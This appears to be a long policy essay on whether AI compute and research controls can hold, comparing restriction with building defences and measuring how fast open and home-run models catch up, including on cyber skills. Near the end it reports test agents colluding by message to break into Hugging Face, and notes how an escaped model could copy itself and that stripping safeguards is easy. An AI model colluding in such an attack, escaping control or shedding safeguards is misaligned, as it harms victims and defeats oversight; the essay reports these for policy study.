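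Unlike inspectors who must find every dangerous machine, governments restricting research could buy time by preventing most discoveries, as long as progress comes from many separate ones. A method that halves the computation needed for training is almost impossible to withdraw once published, but the harm is limited because it brings forward only about eight months of progress at 3× a year. Controlling gradual research therefore resembles Varian's city wall whose strength depends on all the builders' combined work. It becomes a weakest-link problem only if a single discovery is large enough to close most of the gap.

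Matthew Barnett's objection still applies, because much of what governments would suppress is ordinary scientific speech. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within AI.

### Whether cheap training is inevitable

People who want to slow AI disagree about how long restraint could last. Some think it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop, because present methods are so wasteful. They support controls on data centres and powerful chips for as long as these work, which they expect to be about as intrusive as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. But they think such controls can only delay superintelligence. In their view, preventing it indefinitely would take much harsher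 measures, so people will eventually have to learn how to make it safe.

Others think that a society determined to avoid laptop-scale training could do so without harsh measures. Governments could stop improvements in chips and algorithms well before consumer machines could train dangerous AI. Few people try to make nuclear weapons cheaper, partly because the authorities would intervene and partly because the work carries a stigma. If AI research similarly lost its funding and prestige, progress might slow so much that the problem would not arise for generations. Some would also require expensive AI chips to run only signed code.

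The nuclear comparison supports this only up to a point. Scientists can openly study lasers that might make uranium enrichment much cheaper, and the authorities are likely to intervene only when somebody tries to build an enrichment system. A similar rule for AI would block a paper announcing a cheaper way to train models but permit the theoretical work behind it. AI research would also attract more amateurs than bomb design does. Film studios and scientists have other uses for fast processors, so demand for machines that can train models would continue even if AI companies stopped buying them.

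Governments would also have to act before laptops become sufficient, because a cluster can be thousands of times more powerful than a laptop and still be hard for inspectors to find. In the worked example, at 3× a year, 16 H100s become sufficient almost five years before a home graphics card does. A government that waited until home computers were nearly dangerous would already have lost control of small clusters.

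The two sides mostly differ on whether the important discoveries require industrial investment. If they do, governments can slow them by stopping companies from funding them, which is much easier than watching every enthusiast. If a few theorists could make the discoveries without large experiments, the same policy would do little to slow them. It would also remove the impressive products that now show everyone how far AI has advanced, so a breakthrough might come with less warning. Scher and colleagues point out that today's AI needs far more data than a human does. This suggests that much more efficient methods exist, but we can't infer from this how hard they are to find.

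### How much research a limit on chips would prevent

Past discoveries give some evidence about how much hardware researchers need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. Where the original papers gave enough information, he added up the computation used in the experiments reported for each improvement and recorded the combined speed of the chips. He then counted how many of the improvements would have fitted under various limits.

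Either a limit of eight H100s or a limit equal to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements. The researchers who introduced the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's. Nine of the improvements needed negligible computation, many because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, although some required many chips at once for testing.

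This is a problem for the draft agreement, which would leave clusters of twice that size unmonitored. People could still do much of the forbidden research on legal hardware, so governments would have to rely on the legal ban to stop them. Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the agreement, concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would probably need to combine them with legal restrictions.

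The figure of one half is only a rough guide to what would happen under a real limit. Published papers tend to leave out failed experiments, and may also leave out the larger tests a developer needs before using an idea in an expensive training run. If the study had counted these experiments, the limit might look more effective. However, researchers who had only eight chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that suit small machines. Those ideas would be especially useful to someone trying to train a dangerous model on a small cluster.

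A fixed limit may also become more restrictive as research requires more computation. For improvements that needed significant computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold each year. If these trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will require hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. The study counts a minor adjustment the same as the transformer, so it does not measure how much progress the surviving half would have contributed.

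In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring this. They distinguish improvements that help at every scale from those that help mainly in large training runs. They tested some of each on small language models of two sizes and estimated how much extra computation would have produced the same gain. Together, the improvements that help at every scale were equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much computation. Those that depend on scale made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly at the baseline.

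Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions may slow progress but cannot prevent all of it. Their results are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to keep dangerous AI off ordinary machines, although the experiments were tiny. A 3.5-fold gain equals little more than a year of progress at 3× a year. Both their results and the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the owner of a small cluster gains less from the transformer and other improvements that depend on scale. A researcher who could test ideas only on small machines might even discard some of these improvements as failures.

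### A sudden gain in efficiency

Governments can see their limits becoming inadequate when progress is steady, but a sudden improvement might give them little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Sanderson and colleagues compared the first transformers with the best translation systems of the time and put the benefit at 20-fold to 50-fold.

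In the worked example, with progress at 3× a year, a 50-fold improvement today would cut the time before 16 H100s became sufficient from 7.1 years to 3.6. If governments had held progress to 1.3× a year, the same improvement would use up half of the 30 years they had gained. That would be a severe setback, but home computers would still be far from sufficient. A home graphics card would be sufficient immediately only if the improvement were 500,000-fold.

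Current AI depends on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A different approach might produce a bigger jump. Scher and colleagues think other approaches would probably need far less computation, and say the agreement would not be robust if one of them succeeded. The technical body could extend the restrictions to any approach that looked likely to lead to superintelligence, but it might not recognise such an approach in time.

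Models can also become more capable without further training if they use more computation on each task, which a limit on training would not prevent. Peter Barnett notes that if dangerous results require enough computation, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

The best protection against surprises is a wide margin between what unmonitored machines can do and what a dangerous model requires. The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately, for 30 days, when waiting would be dangerous. But lowering the limit from 16 chips to two does not help inspectors find clusters of two chips. Governments therefore have reason to set strict limits early, even though many of the projects those limits stop would have been harmless.

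Peter Barnett recommends that governments take some cheaper steps before deciding on a halt. They could locate existing stocks of AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and encourage small customers to rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips. These steps would slow the spread of hardware, so a later halt would begin with fewer machines to find, but they would not slow algorithmic progress.

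### Leaving home computers alone

Another proposal would let AI keep advancing while leaving home computers unregulated. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe AI chips that each carry an extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could let outsiders verify what the chip had been doing, or block uses that broke agreed rules. International rules might require it on all new data-centre AI chips.

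Aarne and Petrie think governments could likely exempt consumer graphics cards, even though the best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than the best data-centre chips. The exemption would require manufacturers to make the cards less useful in large clusters and governments to prevent stockpiling. A company or state that bought enough cards to matter would probably attract attention. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that anyone will ever be able to train a model that is very powerful for its time across large numbers of home computers. People could still run and modify models on a few cards, but they would be unlikely to pose a significant threat without the weights of a powerful model.

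This exemption depends on the largest developers staying ahead as algorithms improve, which Aarne and Petrie expect for the same reason that Pilz and colleagues gave. These developers can then use their stronger systems to build countermeasures before a dangerous capability becomes cheap. International rules would only have to cover the most powerful models of the day, and regulators would not need to maintain a fixed limit indefinitely.

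This answer would not work under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. The leading models would stop improving, so defenders would have no stronger generation of AI to help them, while any algorithmic progress that escaped the restrictions would bring small clusters closer to the leading models. A halt therefore depends heavily on restricting research, whereas the exemption Aarne and Petrie propose depends on defenders staying ahead.

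Aarne and Petrie do not rule out that even a small amount of consumer computing power could become a serious threat. If it did, they think restrictions on new graphics cards would achieve little, because governments could not practically recall the cards people already own. Intelligence agencies and the police would have to prevent misuse, with help from AI.

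## The case for letting the capability spread and building defences

Some writers would put most of the effort into defences. They accept that dangerous capabilities will become cheap, and doubt that anyone can prevent this for long without intolerable controls. But they argue that one successful attack need not end in catastrophe, because the damage depends partly on how well people have prepared.

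*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. Most AI policy instead tries to change what developers build or who can get it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that this approach becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks helpful uses along with harmful ones. The paper recommends adaptation alongside such limits.

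### Why restriction is brittle

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose restriction more strongly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They reject non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licences to build models, export controls on chips and bans on open weights.

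Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on capable AI models are unenforceable, because many organisations already know how to build such models, criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and governments would have to make the restrictions steadily harsher as training costs fell. They would therefore abandon the restrictions, though other people use the same reasoning to argue for near-total coverage of computing devices. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* reaches the related conclusion that an approach based on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough for weapons of mass destruction, because outsiders cannot detect a capable model's misuse or enforce its safeguards once it runs on local hardware.

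Narayanan and Kapoor also expect non-proliferation to fail suddenly. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they warn that a single breakthrough in cheap training could cause instability, especially if a society has invested in nothing but non-proliferation. A theft of model weights could have the same effect. Restriction also leaves fewer models on the market. If many applications use the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

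Their alternative is resilience, which means acting in advance to make harm less likely and to limit it when it happens. They would place most defences at the points where an attacker has to act in the world. Against phishing, for example, email providers filter suspicious messages, browsers block malicious sites, and employers train their staff, but nobody restricts who can write an email. The filters, blocks and training work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the message, so they do not depend on knowing which computers can run a dangerous model.

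Narayanan and Kapoor think some resilience policies would help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. Others, including support for open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue this second group cautiously and be ready to change course. They regard catastrophe from AI acting against its users' intentions as a speculative risk, and expect downstream defences to help against it too. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely has much less reason to support open models.

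### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts more of the case for restriction. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she agrees that some people will attempt massively harmful attacks with the help of advanced AI and that existing defences cannot reliably stop them, but she rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

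Toner's reason is that policies can aim at two kinds of target. A frontier target is the most capable AI at any given time. Building it continues to require enormous clusters, so governments can track it. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as enough to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Reaching that level keeps getting cheaper, and she writes that a task needing a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

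She compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could easily track the uranium. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For pathogens, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor for outbreaks, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

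The buffer gets longer if developers delay the release of open models, which postpones wide availability, or if forecasters identify a dangerous capability sooner, which lets preparation start earlier. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving such help.

### Why large developers get there first

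The buffer exists because the biggest spenders usually reach a capability before anyone else. Pilz and colleagues explain this with a model of three groups. Large compute investors spend heavily to build the most capable AI. Secondary actors, such as companies adding AI to their products, spend significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors, such as academics and individuals, can afford very little. The model assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that all three benefit equally from efficiency improvements, and that each can use only the models it trains.

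Suppose a model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. As efficiency improves, large investors reach that level first, then secondary actors, and eventually individuals. This spread is the access effect. Pilz and colleagues point out that by the time secondary actors can train a model with Capability X, large investors can train something substantially better. Large investors stay ahead because efficiency also increases what each group can achieve with the same money, which is the performance effect.

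A large developer can keep its lead even as small groups catch up to its present model. Suppose the developer spends $1 billion on training and a small group spends $1 million, while efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year. The developer always gets 1,000 times as much out of its budget, because both benefit equally from the improvement. But the small group can match the developer's present model after ln 1,000 / ln *r* years, which is 6.3 years if efficiency improves by 3× a year, three years at 10×, and 1.7 years at 60×.

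Real developers do not fit these assumptions exactly. Large investors have historically increased their spending and can keep some improvements secret, both of which lengthen their lead. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the buffer for that model's capabilities ends immediately. The lead also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that identify handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra computation could add little. Even near a ceiling, large developers could use their hardware to run many more copies of a model for defence.

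A developer can also reach a dangerous capability without noticing it. Pilz and colleagues warn that, without rigorous testing, some capabilities may be noticed only after a model is widely available. People would then start preparing only after the buffer had ended. Pilz and colleagues therefore want developers to test their models and share information with governments early.

### Relative and absolute danger

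The value of partial coverage depends on whether the danger comes from the gap in capability between attacker and defender or from the attacker's absolute capability. In the example, the gap never closes, but the small group becomes more capable every year.

If danger is relative, an attack succeeds only when the attacker's capability is close to or ahead of the defender's. Partial coverage would then be useful. Governments could oversee large clusters, protect the weights of the most capable models, and leave home computers alone. People could run older models on millions of unwatched machines, but defenders would have better models. The world could tolerate a great deal of leakage as long as that gap stayed wide enough.

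If the danger depends only on the attacker's own capability, an attack succeeds once that capability reaches a certain level, however capable the defender's AI is. Overseeing only the large clusters may keep someone with an ordinary machine from reaching that level for a while. After that, either oversight has to cover nearly every capable machine or something else has to stop the attack.

Most threats probably fall between these extremes. Where a threat falls depends largely on whether defenders can use their better AI to remove a weakness before an attacker exploits it.

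### Software flaws

A head start helps defenders most in software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. Because the mistake exists before the attack, a defender can find and remove it first. Suppose a developer trains a model that finds flaws earlier models missed, and shares it first with the people who maintain operating systems, browsers and industrial software. They use it to search their own code and issue corrections. A year later, attackers can run an equally good model at home, but most of the flaws it can find are gone from any machine with the corrections installed.

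Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have handled such a change before. For years, automated tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in the internet's early years, worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

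Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, is even more optimistic. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he thinks AI will be able to prove mathematically that even a very complicated program is secure. Developers could then rule out many attacks in advance instead of hunting for one flaw after another. But "secure" is hard to define, and he acknowledges that a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still leave out something important.

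Finding a flaw protects no one until someone installs the fix. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often lack the staff to do this quickly. If attackers get an equally good model six months after defenders do, and a hospital takes a year to update its systems, the hospital is exposed for the remaining six months. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what the flaw was, which makes late updating more dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues more broadly that a system that helps defenders identify flaws may help attackers exploit them faster.

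Rushed fixes can also do harm. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, described another rise in cyber incidents. Most came with assurances that no attack had taken place, and some were explained as crashes caused by urgent fixes. He was plainly sceptical of these assurances.

Encryption is a harder case, because a new mathematical method could break a widely used system everywhere at once. Ishtiaque (2026) reported in October, in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, that Buterin himself sees this danger from AI. Replacing the encryption would mean changing an enormous number of devices, and would not protect messages already intercepted and stored.

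In December, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz reported this in *AI #197*, before the details of the underlying advances were clear. He warned that AI would gain capabilities nobody had considered, and that some could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. If he is right, a lead is valuable because it gives people time to make even slow repairs.

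### A pathogen with no countermeasure

A lead in AI helps much less against a new pathogen. Suppose a model is just good enough to help someone make a dangerous virus, and that person can do the laboratory work. A better model might design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others. Meanwhile, the virus would spread without further help from the attacker. If 100 people were infected at the start and the number doubled every week, it would pass one billion within 24 weeks. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid each other and fewer remain to infect, but a vaccine that arrived after a year could still come too late for most victims.

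A still more capable AI might not find a treatment, and it would not help much if testing and manufacturing caused most of the delay. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that somebody developed with a weaker one. They cite a review of military technologies by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that whether attackers or defenders benefit as both invest more varies widely between technologies. Some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker.

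The danger depends almost entirely on whether the attacker's model is good enough, not on whether it is the best, so an unwatched machine running last year's model may be all the attacker needs. Overseeing the largest clusters could delay the attack but not prevent it.

However, defences can raise the level of capability at which the danger begins. Toner's suggestions include antiviral drugs that work against many viruses and better infrastructure for making vaccines quickly. With these in place, the same pathogen would kill far fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose making the pathogen harder to obtain, by tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. None of these measures requires identifying the computer the attacker used.

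The buffer can therefore help against both dangers, but in different ways. Software defenders benefit directly from having the better model, as long as owners keep installing fixes. Against a pathogen, the extra time helps only if governments use it to prepare drugs, equipment and factories. Once those are in place, people are safer even if the gap in AI later closes.

### Who receives the protection

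Vitalik Buterin (2023) set out a broader programme for building defences in *My techno-optimism*. He argued that people need to choose the direction of technology deliberately, because the pursuit of profit will not automatically produce the inventions that can reduce the harm other inventions cause. He calls his approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration" (CryptoSlate, *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks*). Like Bostrom, he wants protective technologies to advance faster than destructive ones, but he also wants to avoid concentrating power.

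His recent statements have focused on that concern. In November, Dobler's *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026) reported that Buterin considers it hopeless to try to slow AI and fears a kind of safety that serves only a few. In December, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) described his objections to "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories take the lead, push for a worldwide halt and share the benefits later. He argued that if several laboratories adopted this plan, each might treat the others as a threat, and they would end up racing. He would spread defensive AI tools widely so that no single organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggested physically splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions to make it harder for one organisation to control them all.

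The technologist Ramez Naam similarly argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that broad access is the best way to let defenders secure their own sites. He considers the concentration of power the greatest risk.

These proposals are hard to combine with a defence that depends on a few developers staying ahead. If a developer publishes its best model, a hospital and the people attacking it get the model on the same day. The hospital might find the flaws in its own systems first because it has access to them, but people facing a new virus have no similar advantage. Splitting a model's weights between countries might avoid dependence on one company without giving every attacker a copy, but the countries would have to keep cooperating.

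Defences may reach only the people who can pay for them, however, unless some effort is made to share them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that large developers will build enough protection on their own, and suggest that governments may need to contract them to do so. They also point out that some defences are intrusive. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation, for example, might mean monitoring their private communications, so a society that chose defence to avoid monitoring everyone's computers could still end up with widespread surveillance.

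### When the buffer is too short

The time available to build defences may be far shorter than the cost of training suggests. Attackers do not need to train a model if they can download one, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Rebuilding the security of a power grid or developing new vaccines can take years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations are slow to adopt it, but they concede that someone who wants to cause harm does not have to wait for organisations to catch up.

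Toner does not claim that her strategy will definitely work. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She would also be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

Some attacks may also be impossible to defeat, however much people prepare and whatever they invent. A longer buffer would only postpone them.

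Supporters of resilience answer that a short buffer is also a problem for restriction. If keeping models from spreading gains only a few months, they argue, governments should use that time to prepare, because extending the delay indefinitely would require ever harsher controls. Preparation is useful even if the forecasts about AI are wrong, since better disease monitoring helps against natural outbreaks and better security helps against human hackers. Supporters do not reject every delay. Toner favours keeping the newest models private for a time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access might help in the short run.

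This is a strong argument against restricting AI while neglecting defences, but it does not show that the defences will be ready in time. Legislatures, agencies, hospitals and businesses must act to build resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming. They think the remedy is better ordinary policymaking, which may be as hard to achieve as strict control.

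Pilz and colleagues accept that defences and the oversight of large clusters might both be inadequate if AI let individuals cause sufficiently great harm, or if models above a certain level of capability were inherently uncontrollable. Governments might then have to halt specific areas of research, which would face the same problems as other attempts at restraint.

Loss of control is a particular problem for this position, because defenders could not safely rely on a more capable AI if they could not control it. Careful developers might also lose some of their lead by putting safety first, and falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build the same system. Toner explicitly limits her argument to misuse, and Naam says he would reconsider if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

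Toner suspects that many people who argue for non-proliferation by talking about terrorists are at least as worried about AI taking over. When she presses them, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is close to what she wants.

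## Whether one unmonitored machine is enough

The argument for near-total coverage assumes that someone could cause a catastrophe with a single ordinary machine. Whether that is true depends on what the machine has to do. It might have to train a dangerous system from scratch, only run or modify a system that somebody else trained, or produce a design, such as one for a pathogen, that people would still have to make and release.

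Training a model, running a finished one, and producing a design need very different hardware. Training mainly takes computation, while running a finished model mainly takes enough memory to hold it. Producing a design may need little of either, because most of the difficulty is in the physical work that follows.

### Training from nothing

No small cluster is close to training a leading general-purpose model. The draft agreement leaves at most 16 H100s unmonitored. In the earlier worked example, algorithms would have to improve for two to seven years before a cluster of that size could train such a model within a year.

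Even an open model from early 2026 would take too much computation to train on one unmonitored machine. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January. At the speeds in the worked example, 16 H100s would take 29 years to do that much computation, and a home graphics card would take 5,800 years. Finishing within a year would take about 465 H100s, which would cost about $14.5 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of that size. A company or a state might therefore be able to train such a model in secret, but a lone enthusiast could not.

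Narrow systems can take much less computation to train. A home graphics card could supply AlphaFold's 10²⁰ FLOP in roughly five weeks. This estimate excludes failed experiments and assumes that the training would fit in the card's memory. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but for tools of its size, the amount of computation is already a weak obstacle to training at home.

### Whether a finished model fits in memory

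To run a model at a useful speed, chips normally have to hold all its weights in their own memory. The weights of the top open models take up about 1,000 GB. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 GB, which is enough for the weights and leaves about 280 GB for the text the model is working on.

The draft agreement would therefore let anyone with 16 H100s run today's top open models without supervision. Scher and colleagues allow this deliberately because they do not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous. But the same cluster could run a dangerous model of similar size if somebody released or stole one. Peter Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on an unmonitored cluster.

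Compression makes this easier. Engineers can store each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. A model with a trillion parameters takes 1 TB at 8 bits each. At about 4 bits, Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the same model takes 540 GB.

Epoch AI also worked out what fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025. Of the card's 32 GB of memory, Epoch AI reserves about 7 GB for the text in progress and 2 GB for supporting software, which leaves about 23 GB for weights. The table applies these figures to different levels of compression. Its chip counts cover only the weights.

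| Storage per parameter | Size of a trillion-parameter model | H100s needed | RTX 5090s needed | Largest model on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 25 | 63 | 11 billion parameters |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 | 32 | 23 billion |
| About 4 bits | 540 GB | 7 | 17 | 40 billion |

A home card thus has far too little memory to hold one of the largest open models. Fitting a trillion parameters into 23 GB would mean storing each one in less than a fifth of a bit, which compression alone will not achieve. Somebody would have to make a much smaller model that was just as capable, or manufacturers would have to sell home cards with far more memory.

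The computer could instead keep most of the weights in its ordinary memory or on its hard disk and fetch them as needed. Epoch AI notes that this usually makes a model much slower. Someone who wants a few questions answered might not mind, but the delay matters a great deal for long tasks. In some tests of hacking ability, a model may use 100 million tokens in a single attempt. At ten tokens a second, that would take almost four months.

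These limits also affect a model that escapes human control. If its weights take up 540 GB or more, it cannot copy itself onto a home computer and keep running at full speed. It has to find a cluster or a smaller model that can do the job.

Modifying a model can take more hardware than running it. If developers adjust all the parameters, they need several times as much memory, because the training software must track every change. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need less hardware. Some harmful changes, such as removing a model's safeguards, are often easy, but teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks would usually be much harder.

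The memory calculation suggests a treaty limit much lower than 16 chips. To keep a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter from fitting on an unmonitored cluster, governments would have to find and monitor every cluster of more than six H100s, including those that fit in an ordinary room.

### How soon open models catch up

A small cluster can run only the models its owner can obtain. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore a rough guide to how soon a dangerous capability would reach people outside the large developers.

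Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The test is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the leading model's, the average lag would be six months.

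The true gap may be wider still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their most capable models to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. But the post also warns that private testers often run open models through outside companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

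Later measurements give a similar range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

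Open models may lag closed ones by a different amount in the skills that matter for a catastrophe than they do on general scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in one such area, cyber skills, in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

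AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack without help on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

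AISI cautions that the longer figure is based on only a few simulated networks, and that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. It also declines to predict whether open models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026. Those two models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded.

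By October the gap looked somewhat wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. A joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, found that it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the tasks.

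If a closed model became catastrophically capable tomorrow and other developers kept publishing as they do now, people with small clusters might have a comparable model in about four to eight months.

### How soon home computers catch up

Home computers are further behind, because the models have to be much smaller. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured this lag by fitting one straight line to the best scores over time among models small enough for a top gaming card, and another to the best scores among models of any size. The small models trailed by an average of about six months on a composite index, seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and twelve months on a ranking based on users' preferences. On that ranking, the small models were improving faster than the leading ones.

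These figures probably overstate what home computers can do. Small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also assumed that the model would handle only about 8,000 tokens at once, but models that reason at length may produce 20,000 in a single answer. Keeping that many tokens in memory takes about 16 GB, which would reduce the largest model that fits on the card from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion.

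More recent scores suggest a lag of at least ten months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, few enough to fit on an RTX 5090 after compression. It scored 145 in Epoch AI's 2026 data, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147. This is only one model, and its score is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI also tested a version hosted by Alibaba, and a compressed copy on a home computer might do slightly worse.

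One engineer expects a longer wait. In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the leading models, so this would put home cards about two years behind them. The forecast is a practitioner's guess and deserves little weight, but it agrees with Toner's estimate of a couple of years.

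These lags measure how long small models take to match earlier test scores. Models that run on a home graphics card might take longer to become capable of carrying out a long attack, especially if that requires keeping a lot of text in memory.

### Where a model alone falls short

A model can do well on short tasks and still fail to complete an attack. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model, Opus 4.6, until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. The network had no defenders, so a well-protected company should be harder to break into. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular likewise found that GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of long attacks but did not finish any of them.

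The next open model could get past the step where this one stopped. Open models can also do real damage without completing a long attack alone. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published browser fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Such attacks are a serious problem for anyone who relies on prompt patching, but they are much less severe than the collapse of a country's infrastructure.

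In the most striking attack by AI agents so far, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026. The research group METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. A single home computer could not run nearly that many copies of a leading model at once.

A 1 TB model leaves 280 GB of memory free on 16 H100s. If each agent needed the 7 GB that Epoch AI allows for a short text, roughly 40 agents could work at the same time, or about 100 if the owner compressed the weights to 4 bits. Agents on long tasks would need more memory each, although some techniques reduce the amount.

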